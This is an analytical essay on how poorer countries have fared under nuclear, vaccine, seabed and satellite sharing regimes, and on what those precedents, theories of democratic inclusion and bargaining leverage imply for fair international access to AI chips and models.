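The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two classes. Countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls for the "fullest possible" exchange of equipment and knowledge. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

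The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige any particular country to sell a reactor. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members, now 48, decide by consensus, and buyers outside the group have no vote on its rules. Since 1992 those rules have generally barred reactor and fuel sales to non-nuclear states that do not open all their nuclear activities to inspection.

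In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its restrictions on nuclear exports, although India had built nuclear weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States wanted India as a strategic partner and persuaded the other suppliers to agree. Countries that had kept their promise not to build weapons could reasonably question whether keeping it had benefited them.

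Indian officials had long described the treaty as "nuclear apartheid". Its rules do create two classes of member, because status depends on a date and no member can move into the higher class. The main defence of the treaty is its record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do: the five above and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Of the countries that joined the treaty as non-nuclear states, only North Korea is known to have built a bomb, and it announced its withdrawal first.

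The treaty is not the only reason more countries haven't built nuclear weapons. American security guarantees gave Germany, Japan and South Korea less reason to build a bomb, and many other countries could not have afforded one. But inspections make it harder to cheat unnoticed, and a country is more likely to go without a bomb if it can see that its neighbours are doing the same. Non-nuclear states may therefore have benefited more from the treaty through safety than through access to technology.

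Disarmament has gone less well. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, but most of the reduction came from decisions and agreements by Washington and Moscow. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026 and that the two still hold 90% of the warheads.

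Non-nuclear states once had a strong bargaining position because they could threaten to let the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse. The treaty was to run for 25 years, after which a majority of its members could extend it for a fixed period or for good. In 1995 the members extended it for good, and non-nuclear states gave up that threat in exchange for a list of political commitments and a stronger review process.

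The NPT review conferences, held about every five years, aim for a text that everyone accepts. Members last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The May 2026 conference was the third in a row to fail. Goodman argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that it deadlocked over Iran. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that members remain divided over peaceful uses as well as weapons.

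The promise of peaceful nuclear technology has helped most where the technology is cheap. Just over 30 countries operate nuclear power stations, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. Many more use radiation to treat cancer or control insect pests, often with help from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Covid vaccines

Rich countries began ordering Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, before anyone knew which ones would work. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in the medical journal BMJ that by mid-November buyers had reserved 7.48 billion doses. High-income countries, with 14% of the world's people, had reserved 51% of them. These orders helped pay for factories and trials, so they probably increased the total supply. They also put the countries that had paid early at the front of the queue, as prepaid orders do for chips.

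COVAX was the alternative. The vaccine alliance Gavi, the research fund CEPI and the World Health Organization (WHO) set it up in 2020 to buy vaccines for many countries at once, with donors paying for 92 poorer ones. It planned to supply each country in proportion to population until it had enough for 20% of its people. The three organisations and their main donors had more control over COVAX than the countries that depended on it.

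COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until mid-January 2022. Its funding came after rich countries had placed their orders, and it relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government held back exports for most of the year. Donations from rich countries filled part of the gap, but many arrived at short notice and close to their expiry dates. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose.

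COVAX was still worth having. It had delivered almost two billion Covid-19 vaccine doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023, including, by Gavi's count, about three-quarters of those that low-income countries received. But much of its supply arrived after the worst of the emergency.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to avoid a repeat. Under its central bargain, countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous new pathogens, and participating manufacturers share the resulting products. In a pandemic emergency, these manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of their production as it left the factory, at least half of that as a donation.

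In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Vaccine makers and foreign laboratories needed the samples. The dispute led WHO members to agree in 2011 on a flu framework under which manufacturers sign contracts before a pandemic begins. Through these contracts, the WHO has secured roughly a tenth of future pandemic flu vaccine production. No flu pandemic has occurred since 2011, so the contracts are untested.

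The wider agreement is not yet in force because countries cannot sign or ratify it without its annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, which is unfinished (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. After another round in November, they promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

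Developed and developing countries disagree mainly about enforcement. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want people to be able to download genetic sequences anonymously. This would be convenient for researchers, but if nobody knows which company used a sequence, nobody can ask it for vaccines later. The Cali Fund for genetic data has the same problem. In September the two sides were also still discussing which laboratories and databases could take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands.

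Developing countries' bargaining power depends on acting together. African governments weaken it when they make separate deals promising the United States specimens in return for health funding, because with each deal American companies need the shared system less.

### What helped the latecomers

| Resource | What latecomers were promised | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positions | One reserved position per country | ITU members, with one vote each | 9 and 15 of about 230 converted for use by 2023 |
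| Deep seabed | Half of each nodule area that rich countries apply for | The Authority's council, where any of four groups can block | Exploration, but no mining income |
| Nuclear technology | Peaceful use, in exchange for giving up weapons | Treaty members on reviews, suppliers on exports | Nine nuclear-armed states, just over 30 with nuclear power |
| Covid vaccines | Doses for 20% of each population | COVAX's founders and donors | Under half of the 2021 target delivered on time |

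Reserving a share before anyone uses it protects latecomers from being shut out for good. Malawi could recover a good orbital position for television satellites only because it had once had one. But a reservation alone rarely enables a country to start using its share. The country also needs money or a partner, and a partner can leave, as Nauru found when The Metals Company turned to the US government. COVAX had a different problem because its contracts were for doses that others still had to manufacture, and the Indian government could stop those doses at the border.

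Votes helped latecomers write and repair rules, but did less to make powerful countries obey them. To bring in the rich countries, the majority that wrote the seabed convention had to give up much of what it had won, and the United States still stayed out. A consensus rule helps latecomers even less, because it lets nuclear powers as well as latecomers block a text.

Some countries made the clearest gains because they had something others needed. Indonesia had virus samples, and India was a valuable partner for the United States. But only some latecomers have this kind of power, and they may use it at the expense of the others. In 2021, India used its vaccine factories to protect Indians, partly by keeping doses from Africans. Four systems are too few to reliably separate the effects of votes and bargaining power, especially as the same countries often had both.

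### What carries over to chips and models

An orbital position can sit empty for decades and still be usable, but a fixed reserve of chips would become outdated even faster than the ITU's plan did with its 5.5-metre antennas. The Pandemic Agreement's formula would suit chips better, because a percentage of current production always includes the newest products. Because idle chips are expensive, a country that could not yet use its share would also need permission to rent it out, as Tonga rented out its orbital positions.

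A country may likewise be allotted AI chips that it can't afford. The American country cap of 2025 would have let Malawi import 50,000 H100s. At a commonly reported price of $25,000 each, they would have cost $1.25 billion, not counting a building or electricity. Most poor countries would benefit more from a smaller amount of computing power with the running costs paid than from the right to buy many chips.

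Chips also resemble vaccines in that a few companies make them and governments can stop them at the border. Delivery of promised chips therefore depends on the manufacturer's contract and an export licence. COVAX suffered from relying on one large supplier, and a scheme to share chips could have the same problem because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Any reserve would have to be in place before a shortage, since COVAX found its vaccine orders already behind those of rich countries by 2021.

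The seabed rule that one side divides and the other chooses could be useful when a cloud company offers computing power to poorer countries. If the company had to split its capacity into two lots and let the recipients pick one, it would have little reason to fill one lot with its oldest chips. The recipients would need enough expertise to judge which lot is better.

The nuclear bargain is the closest precedent for models, because in both cases governments want to spread a technology's benefits without spreading its dangers. Countries could accept inspections of their large data centres in return for reliable access to strong models. Inspectors can count chips in a building much as they count fuel rods, but they cannot count copies of an open-weight model. The nuclear record also suggests that recipient states should get their access guaranteed in the agreement itself, or suppliers will set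 the terms later without them. It also suggests that recipients should insist that the agreement end on a set date unless they vote to renew it.

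## Do people affected by an allocation have a right to take part in it?

Political philosophers disagree about whether people should have a say in foreign decisions that affect them. Their arguments give good support to a right to be heard when the stakes are high, but much weaker support to a right to vote on another country's export rules. Whether anyone has a right to the chips themselves is a separate question, because people can have a fair say and still not get what they wanted.

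### Everyone who is affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, illustrates its appeal with an imaginary nuclear test. The US government can hold the test over Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, or near the southern border, where the wind would carry it to Mexico. Americans choose the border in a referendum. This decision was perfectly democratic if only citizens are entitled to a say.

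The all-affected principle is also a possible answer to what Frederick Whelan, in a 1983 essay, called the boundary problem. People cannot settle by voting who gets to vote, because someone would first have to decide who may take part in that vote. Whelan worried that the principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Licences for Malaysian data centres would need a different electorate from H200 sales to China. Arrhenius replies that this rules out the principle only as an everyday procedure, and that people can still use it as an ideal for judging the procedures they have, much as a utilitarian can aim at the greatest happiness without calculating it before every action.

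Robert Goodin explained a deeper difficulty in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), which is that who is affected depends on what is decided. Suppose the US government is considering whether to give Kenya 10,000 chips. Agreeing would clearly affect Kenyans, but refusing would leave Kenya with exactly what it had before, so on a literal reading the decision would affect nobody there. Officials would therefore have to know the result before they knew who could take part.

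Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, includes everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". If only the outcomes under discussion counted, Ugandans would have no claim when officials discuss only whether to supply Kenya or Ghana, simply because nobody had proposed supplying Uganda. Almost any government could decide something that affects almost anyone, so he ends up with a single worldwide electorate that votes on everything.

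Goodin sees little harm in including people with nothing at stake, because he expects them to vote at random and cancel each other out. This assumes that people vote purely on their interests, but a government with no interest in chips might vote with an ally or trade its vote for something else. Goodin also accepts that a world electorate may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people care so little about strangers. As a fallback, he proposed in 2007 that international law compensate people for the effects of foreign decisions. This would work better for pollution than for chips, because a court would have to guess what a country would have achieved with chips it never received.

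*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critical essay, agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one. But it concludes that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of showing where one electorate should end and another begin, because everyone would belong to every electorate.

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, doubts that having interests at stake gives people a right to take part. Job applicants have a lot at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand that the committee consider them impartially. Miller thinks that people affected by a decision can similarly demand due consideration in most cases, consultation in some, and a place among those who decide only occasionally.

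The comparison with hiring fits chips only in part. A job candidate who accepts being kept off the hiring committee would still have good reason to object if another candidate's mother chaired it. US officials are not impartial either when American and foreign buyers want the same chips, because they work for the American buyers.

### Only those subject to coercion

Some philosophers require a stronger connection than being affected. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel argued that demanding duties of economic justice exist only among people who live under the same state, because it coerces them and also claims to act in their name. Foreigners are subject to a state's immigration rules but do not have to accept them as their own, so Nagel thought the rules need only respect basic human rights. He was writing more about fair shares than about votes, but his view would leave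 a foreign chip buyer with little claim to either.

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, also starts from coercion but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that a threat of force subjects someone to another's will, even if they have plenty of other good options. Anyone who believes in democracy must therefore accept that the people a state threatens should have an actual say in its laws, including the foreigners its border guards threaten. Abizadeh suggests joint international bodies, or rights for some foreigners to take part in a country's own policymaking. He would give more say to foreigners with more at stake, and perhaps the most to citizens.

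Whether an export licence coerces people abroad depends on which people. By Abizadeh's test, a state subjects someone to a coercive threat if four things are true and the penalty involves physical force, such as prison:

- The state tells the person that it will impose a penalty if they do a certain thing.
- The person would be worse off with the penalty, and so has a reason not to do it.
- The state makes the threat in order to give them that reason.
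- The person believes the state can and will carry it out.

People who wilfully violate US export rules can face up to 20 years in prison. The table shows how the test applies to the remote-access rule of November 2026.

| Person | What the rule does to them | Coerced by Abizadeh's test? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exporter in California | Threatens prison for shipping without a required licence | Yes, but probably has a vote in US elections |
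| Manager of a Malaysian data centre with US chips | Threatens prison for moving the chips, or changing their use, without a required licence | Yes, if the manager believes the US could enforce it |
| Malaysian company whose supplier cannot get a licence | Stops a purchase | Not by the refusal itself |
| Patient whose hospital wanted to rent that company's chips | May mean a slower or worse service | No |

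The rule mainly coerces people who handle chips, while many of those who go without them are affected only indirectly. Coercion therefore seems too narrow to be the only test. Warships in a naval blockade threaten the captains of cargo ships, not the townspeople who run out of food, but it would be strange to say that only the captains have a complaint. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) treats being subject to a law as one way of being affected by it, which seems a better way to combine the two ideas.

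Miller had made a different objection to Abizadeh's argument in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010). He distinguished between coercing people and preventing them from doing something, and argued that prevention need not harm their autonomy, because a person who cannot enter one country may still have a good range of choices elsewhere. Abizadeh replied in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010) that this distinction would exempt much of the criminal law, including the law against murder, from any need for democratic approval. If Jane credibly threatens to kill Peter for eating at a particular Thai restaurant, she coerces him even though he could eat somewhere else.

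Abizadeh's argument is stronger, but a Malaysian data-centre operator has a reasonable claim to a say in the November rule on either view. Miller accepts that people have a democratic claim when a law compels them to do something specific, and the rule requires data centres abroad to find out who owns their customers. An operator could have avoided this task by never buying American chips, but cannot easily avoid it once its data centre is full of them.

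Miller prefers that states generally stop making laws that reach so far abroad and make reciprocal arrangements with other governments instead. Criddle (2024), in *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, reaches a similar position through international law. He argues that a state violates another people's right to self-determination when it imposes rules they have not freely accepted, though it may enforce norms they share, such as those in a treaty.

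On this reasoning, the United States could justify refusing to ship chips from California much more easily than telling a data centre in Malaysia which Chinese customers to serve. It could also defend a rule against helping anyone make biological weapons, since nearly every country has joined the treaty that bans them, but Malaysia has not agreed to limit Chinese AI companies' computing power.

### Influence in proportion to stakes

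In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it, which avoids a sharp line between people with a full say and people with none. On this view, equal votes are right for a national election, where citizens have roughly equal stakes, but wrong where a few people stand to lose a great deal.

Suppose ten countries of equal population vote on reserving some computing power for those that have little. Six rich countries would each lose 1 unit of benefit, and four poor ones would each gain 3. With equal votes, the proposal fails six to four. If each country's vote counts in proportion to its stake, the proposal passes 12 to 6, and the ten countries together are 6 units better off. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that such weighted voting always picks the option with the greater total benefit if everyone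 votes in their own interest and the weights are accurate.

Their formula can also give priority to the worst-off. Suppose each poor country would gain only 1 unit, going from 1 to 2, while each rich country would still lose 1, going from 100 to 99. The proposal fails by 6 to 4 if stakes are counted in plain units. But a unit probably matters more to a country that has almost nothing. The formula can reflect this by measuring each country's position as the square root of its units, which makes a poor country's stake about 0.41 and a rich country's about 0.05. The proposal then passes by about 1.66 to 0.30.

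Stakes are hard to measure. A government could exaggerate its need for chips to gain voting weight. Stakes also depend on the options. Malaysia might care a great deal whether it gets no chips or 10,000 but very little whether it gets 10,000 or 11,000, so its weight would have to differ from one vote to the next. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer the principle as a guideline, not an exact formula.

China is an awkward case for the principle because few countries have more at stake in American chip controls. A simple version would give one of the largest shares of influence to the country the controls are meant to restrain. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reply that stakes are about how well people's lives go, judged by a theory of justice. A Chinese patient's health would then count as much as an American's, while the Chinese government's wish for better weapons might count for nothing. However,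 Washington and Beijing would have to agree on that theory before they could use it to compare stakes.

A country that dislikes American terms may be able to buy from Huawei instead. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call this option "exit" and think it can replace having a say only in large, anonymous groups making fairly simple decisions. Washington can infer from losing a customer that something was wrong with its terms, but not which condition the customer found unreasonable.

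### Does anyone owe others a share?

Even if Kenyans had a full say over American chip exports, they might have no claim to the chips. Discussions of property claims usually start with John Locke, who argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people come to own unclaimed land by working on it, at least where they leave "enough, and as good" for others.

Robert Nozick loosened this condition in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people could take something unowned as long as this left nobody worse off than if everyone had remained free to use it. On his view, a person may not take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. But a researcher who makes a new drug from ingredients that others can easily get may refuse to sell it, because the refusal leaves patients no worse off than they were before the invention.

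Nvidia and Anthropic resemble Nozick's researcher more than the owner of the waterhole, since H100s and Claude models would not exist if nobody had developed them. But the ingredients are not equally available to everyone, because early buyers have reserved much of the memory and factory capacity, and developers have trained their models on text and recordings that other people made. The researcher also decides for himself whether to sell, whereas the US government stops Nvidia from selling to many customers it wants to supply. An argument from property rights would protect the company's choice of customers, so it counts against export controls unless they have another justification, such as safety.

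In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls argued that well-ordered peoples must help "burdened" societies, which lack the resources, skills or political traditions to run decent institutions, until those societies can manage their own affairs. After that, he thought, well-ordered peoples have no further duty to reduce inequality. He imagined two equally wealthy countries, one of which industrialises while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls saw no reason to tax it for the other's benefit.

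By Rawls's standard, a country that needs more computing power to run its clinics or collect its taxes might have a claim to some, but not to as much as the United States has. His example fits a rich country that neglected its chip industry better than it fits Malawi, which never had a realistic chance to build one.

Charles Beitz had already argued for much wider duties in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He thought countries should share the benefits of natural resources, because nobody deserves to be born above a copper deposit. He also argued that trade had tied countries together so closely that Rawls's principle for a single society, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off, should apply worldwide. His resource argument covers the minerals in a chip but not the skill needed to make it. His trade argument covers more, because a single chip depends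 on work in several countries, though a critic could say that relying on this work gives Malawi a weaker claim than Taiwan.

Thomas Pogge argued in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that rich governments harm the poor by upholding international rules that predictably keep people in avoidable poverty. His argument relied on the duty not to harm others, which even most libertarians accept. He proposed that countries pay a small charge on the natural resources they use or sell, enough to raise about 1% of the world's income for the poorest.

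Applying this to chips requires a judgement about what counts as harm. The United States does not obviously harm Malawi by not giving it H100s. It comes closer to harming a Malaysian company when it stops a willing seller from supplying that company while making it easier for American competitors to equip data centres in Malaysia. But that harm may be justified if the restriction prevents a serious attack.

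### Denying access and denying a voice

Refusing people a share is different from refusing to hear them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey make this distinction for prisoners, who may lose their liberty but still have a stake in how their country is governed, and conclude that taking away their right to vote is usually unjustified. Having a say can mean getting advance notice, a chance to comment, a reasoned reply, a vote or a veto, and a reason to deny someone a veto may not be a reason to deny them notice.

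The danger of misuse is the best reason for denying access. If a buyer would probably use a model to attack power stations, people in every country, including the buyer's neighbours, have an interest in the seller refusing. But this reason applies only to buyers who pose a real risk, and it is weaker when they can easily get something just as dangerous elsewhere. It rarely justifies denying buyers a say in the decision, because they can challenge the evidence against them without being given access.

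The right to take part has exceptions. Officials may have to keep intelligence sources or unrepaired software flaws secret, and a government that plans to evade a control should not have a veto over it. Miller notes that people who want to join a group may have no claim to take part in its decisions if they have "sinister interests", opposed to those of most of the group. Governments could easily abuse this exception by treating every commercial rival as sinister.

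An emergency can justify restricting access before consulting the people affected. If attackers are already using a model, people might die during weeks of consultation, and a public notice might show other attackers what to look for. This supports a short restriction with an end date and a prompt hearing afterwards. The order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave users no end date. Urgency also doesn't explain why foreign governments had no formal part in drafting the AI Diffusion Rule, which US agencies worked on for a year.

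Governments also have duties to their own citizens, who elect them and pay for them. Ryngaert, in *Extraterritorial State Action in the Global Interest*, reports the philosopher Simon Caney's view that states may pursue their own ends "within the context of a fair overall framework". That view could justify supplying chips to an American hospital before an equally needy foreign one, but it's a poor reason to put an American advertising company ahead of a foreign hospital that urgently needs them.

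Citizens also have an interest in governing themselves, and they would lose some of that self-government if foreigners could outvote them on national security. This is a strong argument against giving foreigners a majority or a veto, but a much weaker one for ignoring them, because US officials can listen to Malaysia's objections and still decide in favour of Americans.

### When is an international body legitimate?

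If countries did create a body to share out chips or models, they would need some way to judge whether others should respect its decisions. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed one for international institutions in general in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They thought government consent was too weak a test by itself, because some governments are dictatorships and weak states often cannot afford to refuse. They thought worldwide democracy was too strong a test, since nobody could achieve it soon. They asked instead whether an institution:

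- has the continuing consent of democratic governments;
- avoids persistent violations of basic human rights;
- brings benefits that no feasible alternative would match;
- largely keeps to its own procedures and stated goals;
- gives outsiders enough reliable information to judge its work and lets them challenge its terms, including whom it answers to.

Many members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group are democracies, and its controls have probably made the world safer. But it departed from its own rules for India in 2008, and the buyers it restricts have no vote. Buchanan and Keohane did not design their standard for national agencies, but parts of it are useful for judging them too. For example, the November 2026 rule was published with an invitation to comment, which gave people more information and more opportunity to challenge it than the private letter Anthropic received in June did.

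Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, points out that countries limited arbitrary rule and made rulers accountable to a limited group of people before they gave everyone a vote. If global democracy develops in the same way, a duty to give foreign governments reasons for an allocation could be worth having long before anyone agrees on a vote.

Governments that do not represent their people are a problem for all of these proposals. Iran's government has signed the WAICO agreement, but an Iranian doctor might want a medical model while the government would prefer one for surveillance. If Iran had votes in proportion to its people's stakes, its government would gain influence from their needs without having to meet those needs. Buchanan and Keohane avoid this by seeking the consent of democratic governments, but that leaves people in dictatorships with nobody to consent for them.

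One possibility is to appoint guardians, an idea Goodin discusses for people who cannot vote, such as future generations. He thinks a good guardian needs to know those people's interests and be willing to act on them even when the guardian's own interests differ. A group of exiled Iranian doctors might qualify, but Iranians could not easily choose or remove them. Buchanan and Keohane give independent organisations the smaller role of checking an institution's information and challenging its decisions. This is less risky than giving them votes, because an institution can reject a bad argument from a self-appointed group but would have to count its vote.

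## What voice and bargaining power do excluded states have?

Excluded states can speak at several international meetings on AI, but these meetings have no power to supply chips, grant licences or provide access to models. Governments that have obtained better access have usually had something that the US government or an American company wanted. Open-weight models, most of them Chinese, now give nearly every country a second source of models, but not of the chips needed to run them.

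| Forum | Who takes part | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, as individuals | One report a year, without policy prescriptions |
| UN Global Dialogue | Any UN member, plus companies and civil society | A summary by the two co-chairs |
| Delhi summit, February 2026 | About 118 countries | A voluntary declaration |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | At first six governments, ten companies and four non-profit groups | Promises with no timetable or penalties |
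| Guterres's proposed framework | All UN members, if they agree to negotiate | Nothing yet |

### The United Nations

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, which set up two bodies on AI in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), its 40 members serve for three years and do not represent their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. The panel publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

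The United States called both bodies an overreach of the UN's mandate and demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted to appoint them and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The majority could overrule the United States on this because a panel of scientists doesn't need American chips or permission.

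The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. According to the report, the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The panel's co-chairs, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Governments can cite the report when they ask for more computing power, but nobody has to respond.

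The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time on 6 and 7 July, also in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues describe it as a meeting of all 193 member states, but the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries. In written submissions beforehand, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, then wrote a summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's points of agreement, which include the need for sustained investment to close gaps in computing power, data and skills, but the summary commits no government to pay for it.

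The founding resolution also limits both bodies to non-military matters. The United States defends its chip controls largely by citing military uses of AI, so delegates can discuss who lacks computing power but not the main US justification for withholding it.

The next session, in New York in May 2027, may come closer to a negotiation. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. After that, the Dialogue can meet again only if the General Assembly renews its mandate. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the process cannot bind the United States or China, but could help other countries make their rules compatible. A software company in Costa Rica, for example, might then have to prove its product is safe only once, rather than for every market.

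### Delhi, Paris and Bridgetown

About 118 countries took part in India's AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) shows that 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The list includes the United States and China but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries, and it omits Nigeria and South Africa.

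The part of the declaration most relevant to access concerns a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to help countries obtain basic AI resources. The endorsers only "take note of" this "voluntary and non-binding framework", so they have not promised to follow it, even voluntarily. That probably made it easier for both the United States and China to sign. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the summit week as stronger on investment than on binding commitments.

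President Macron of France gathered a smaller group on 9 November. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the first governments to sign the resulting Paris Call were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the leaders of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting. Their countries were not among the first signers. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories.

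The signers of the Paris Call promised a common way to test advanced models, a public collection of test results and faster warnings about serious incidents. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). These measures would give an excluded state information more than access. A health ministry in Sierra Leone, for instance, could read the test results before choosing a model, without paying for its own tests.

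On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that he wanted "independent and credible oversight". He leaves office at the end of December, and the UN has yet to choose his successor. His proposal deals with risk, not with who gets chips. Guterres has separately proposed a global fund to build AI capacity, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). If it received contributions, the fund would do more than the framework for countries with little computing power.

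### People without a government to speak for them

Opening the Geneva session, Guterres described AI as an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent" (the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Members of the public could attend only through a government or an organisation. More than 1,000 organisations attended (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*), so a Māori broadcaster or a Kurdish language group could in principle have spoken there. But help with travel depends on voluntary donations, and only governments can vote on the Dialogue's future.

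Experts cannot replace representatives of the affected communities. The UN chose its panel members for their expertise, balanced them by region and gender, and reserved no seats for Indigenous peoples or stateless communities. The four non-profit signers of the Paris Call (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri) are research and policy groups that no affected community elected. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, based on discussions in Geneva, asks governments to ensure "meaningful participation" for civil society when they build AI capacity.

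Taiwan has no vote in the UN General Assembly, but its chip factories give its government far more influence over the supply of computing power than most of the 163 delegations in Geneva have.

### When does a needed input become leverage?

A model of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 helps to explain what leverage is. Suppose a deal between country K and the United States would bring them 10 units of benefit in total. If the talks fail, K ends up with *k* units and the United States with *u*. Two equally skilled bargainers would split equally whatever they gain by agreeing, so K receives

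*k* + (10 − *k* − *u*)/2 = 5 + (*k* − *u*)/2.

If K and the Americans would both end up with nothing without a deal, K gets 5 units. If K could instead gain 4 units by buying from China, it gets 7 from the Americans without actually doing so.

K can also improve its terms by threatening to withhold goods such as memory chips. If withholding them would leave the United States 6 units worse off and K only 2, K again gets 7. But if the United States would retaliate and raise K's loss to 8, K gets only 4, less than it would get without the threat. A country therefore gains from a threat only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than itself and the other side believes it would do so.

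The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls this a bargaining chip, but the Netherlands would find it hard to use against Washington. An embargo would take time to hurt, because chip makers would keep the machines they already have, at least while they could service them. It would also hurt ASML and TSMC, and some of the machines contain American technology that brings them under US export rules.

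Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for defence and sales. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that Washington could use such security ties, or new licence conditions on chips, to discourage middle powers from building a common AI effort. A government can also lose control of an important company through a sale. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and Chatham House now regards this as a major strategic loss for Britain.

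Evidence from American policy is mixed on whether states that supply these inputs get better treatment. The chip rule of January 2025 exempted the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan from its country caps. But it also exempted New Zealand and Ireland, which control no comparable part of the supply chain, and the Commerce Department gave other reasons for its choices. When the department suddenly restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, Dutch and Korean users lost access along with everyone else. Supplying an essential part may still help a government when Washington plans a policy over many months.

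Energy and money worked better for the United Arab Emirates, which Chatham House says used both, along with its geopolitical position, to secure American data centres and access to advanced models. Minerals usually give a country less bargaining power than a machine that only one firm can make, because buyers can often get them from another producer. Still, Zambia's copper may have helped it get better terms in health talks with Washington.

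### Large markets and joint buying

A large market gives its government influence over companies that want to sell there. Brookings notes that big American technology companies have changed their behaviour to keep access to Europe. Macron wants to use this influence for AI safety. He told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before entering a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

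This influence is weaker against a government. Anthropic could not legally serve European customers in June while the American order was in force, however much it wanted their business. European leaders could only argue that the order would cost American companies sales in the long run.

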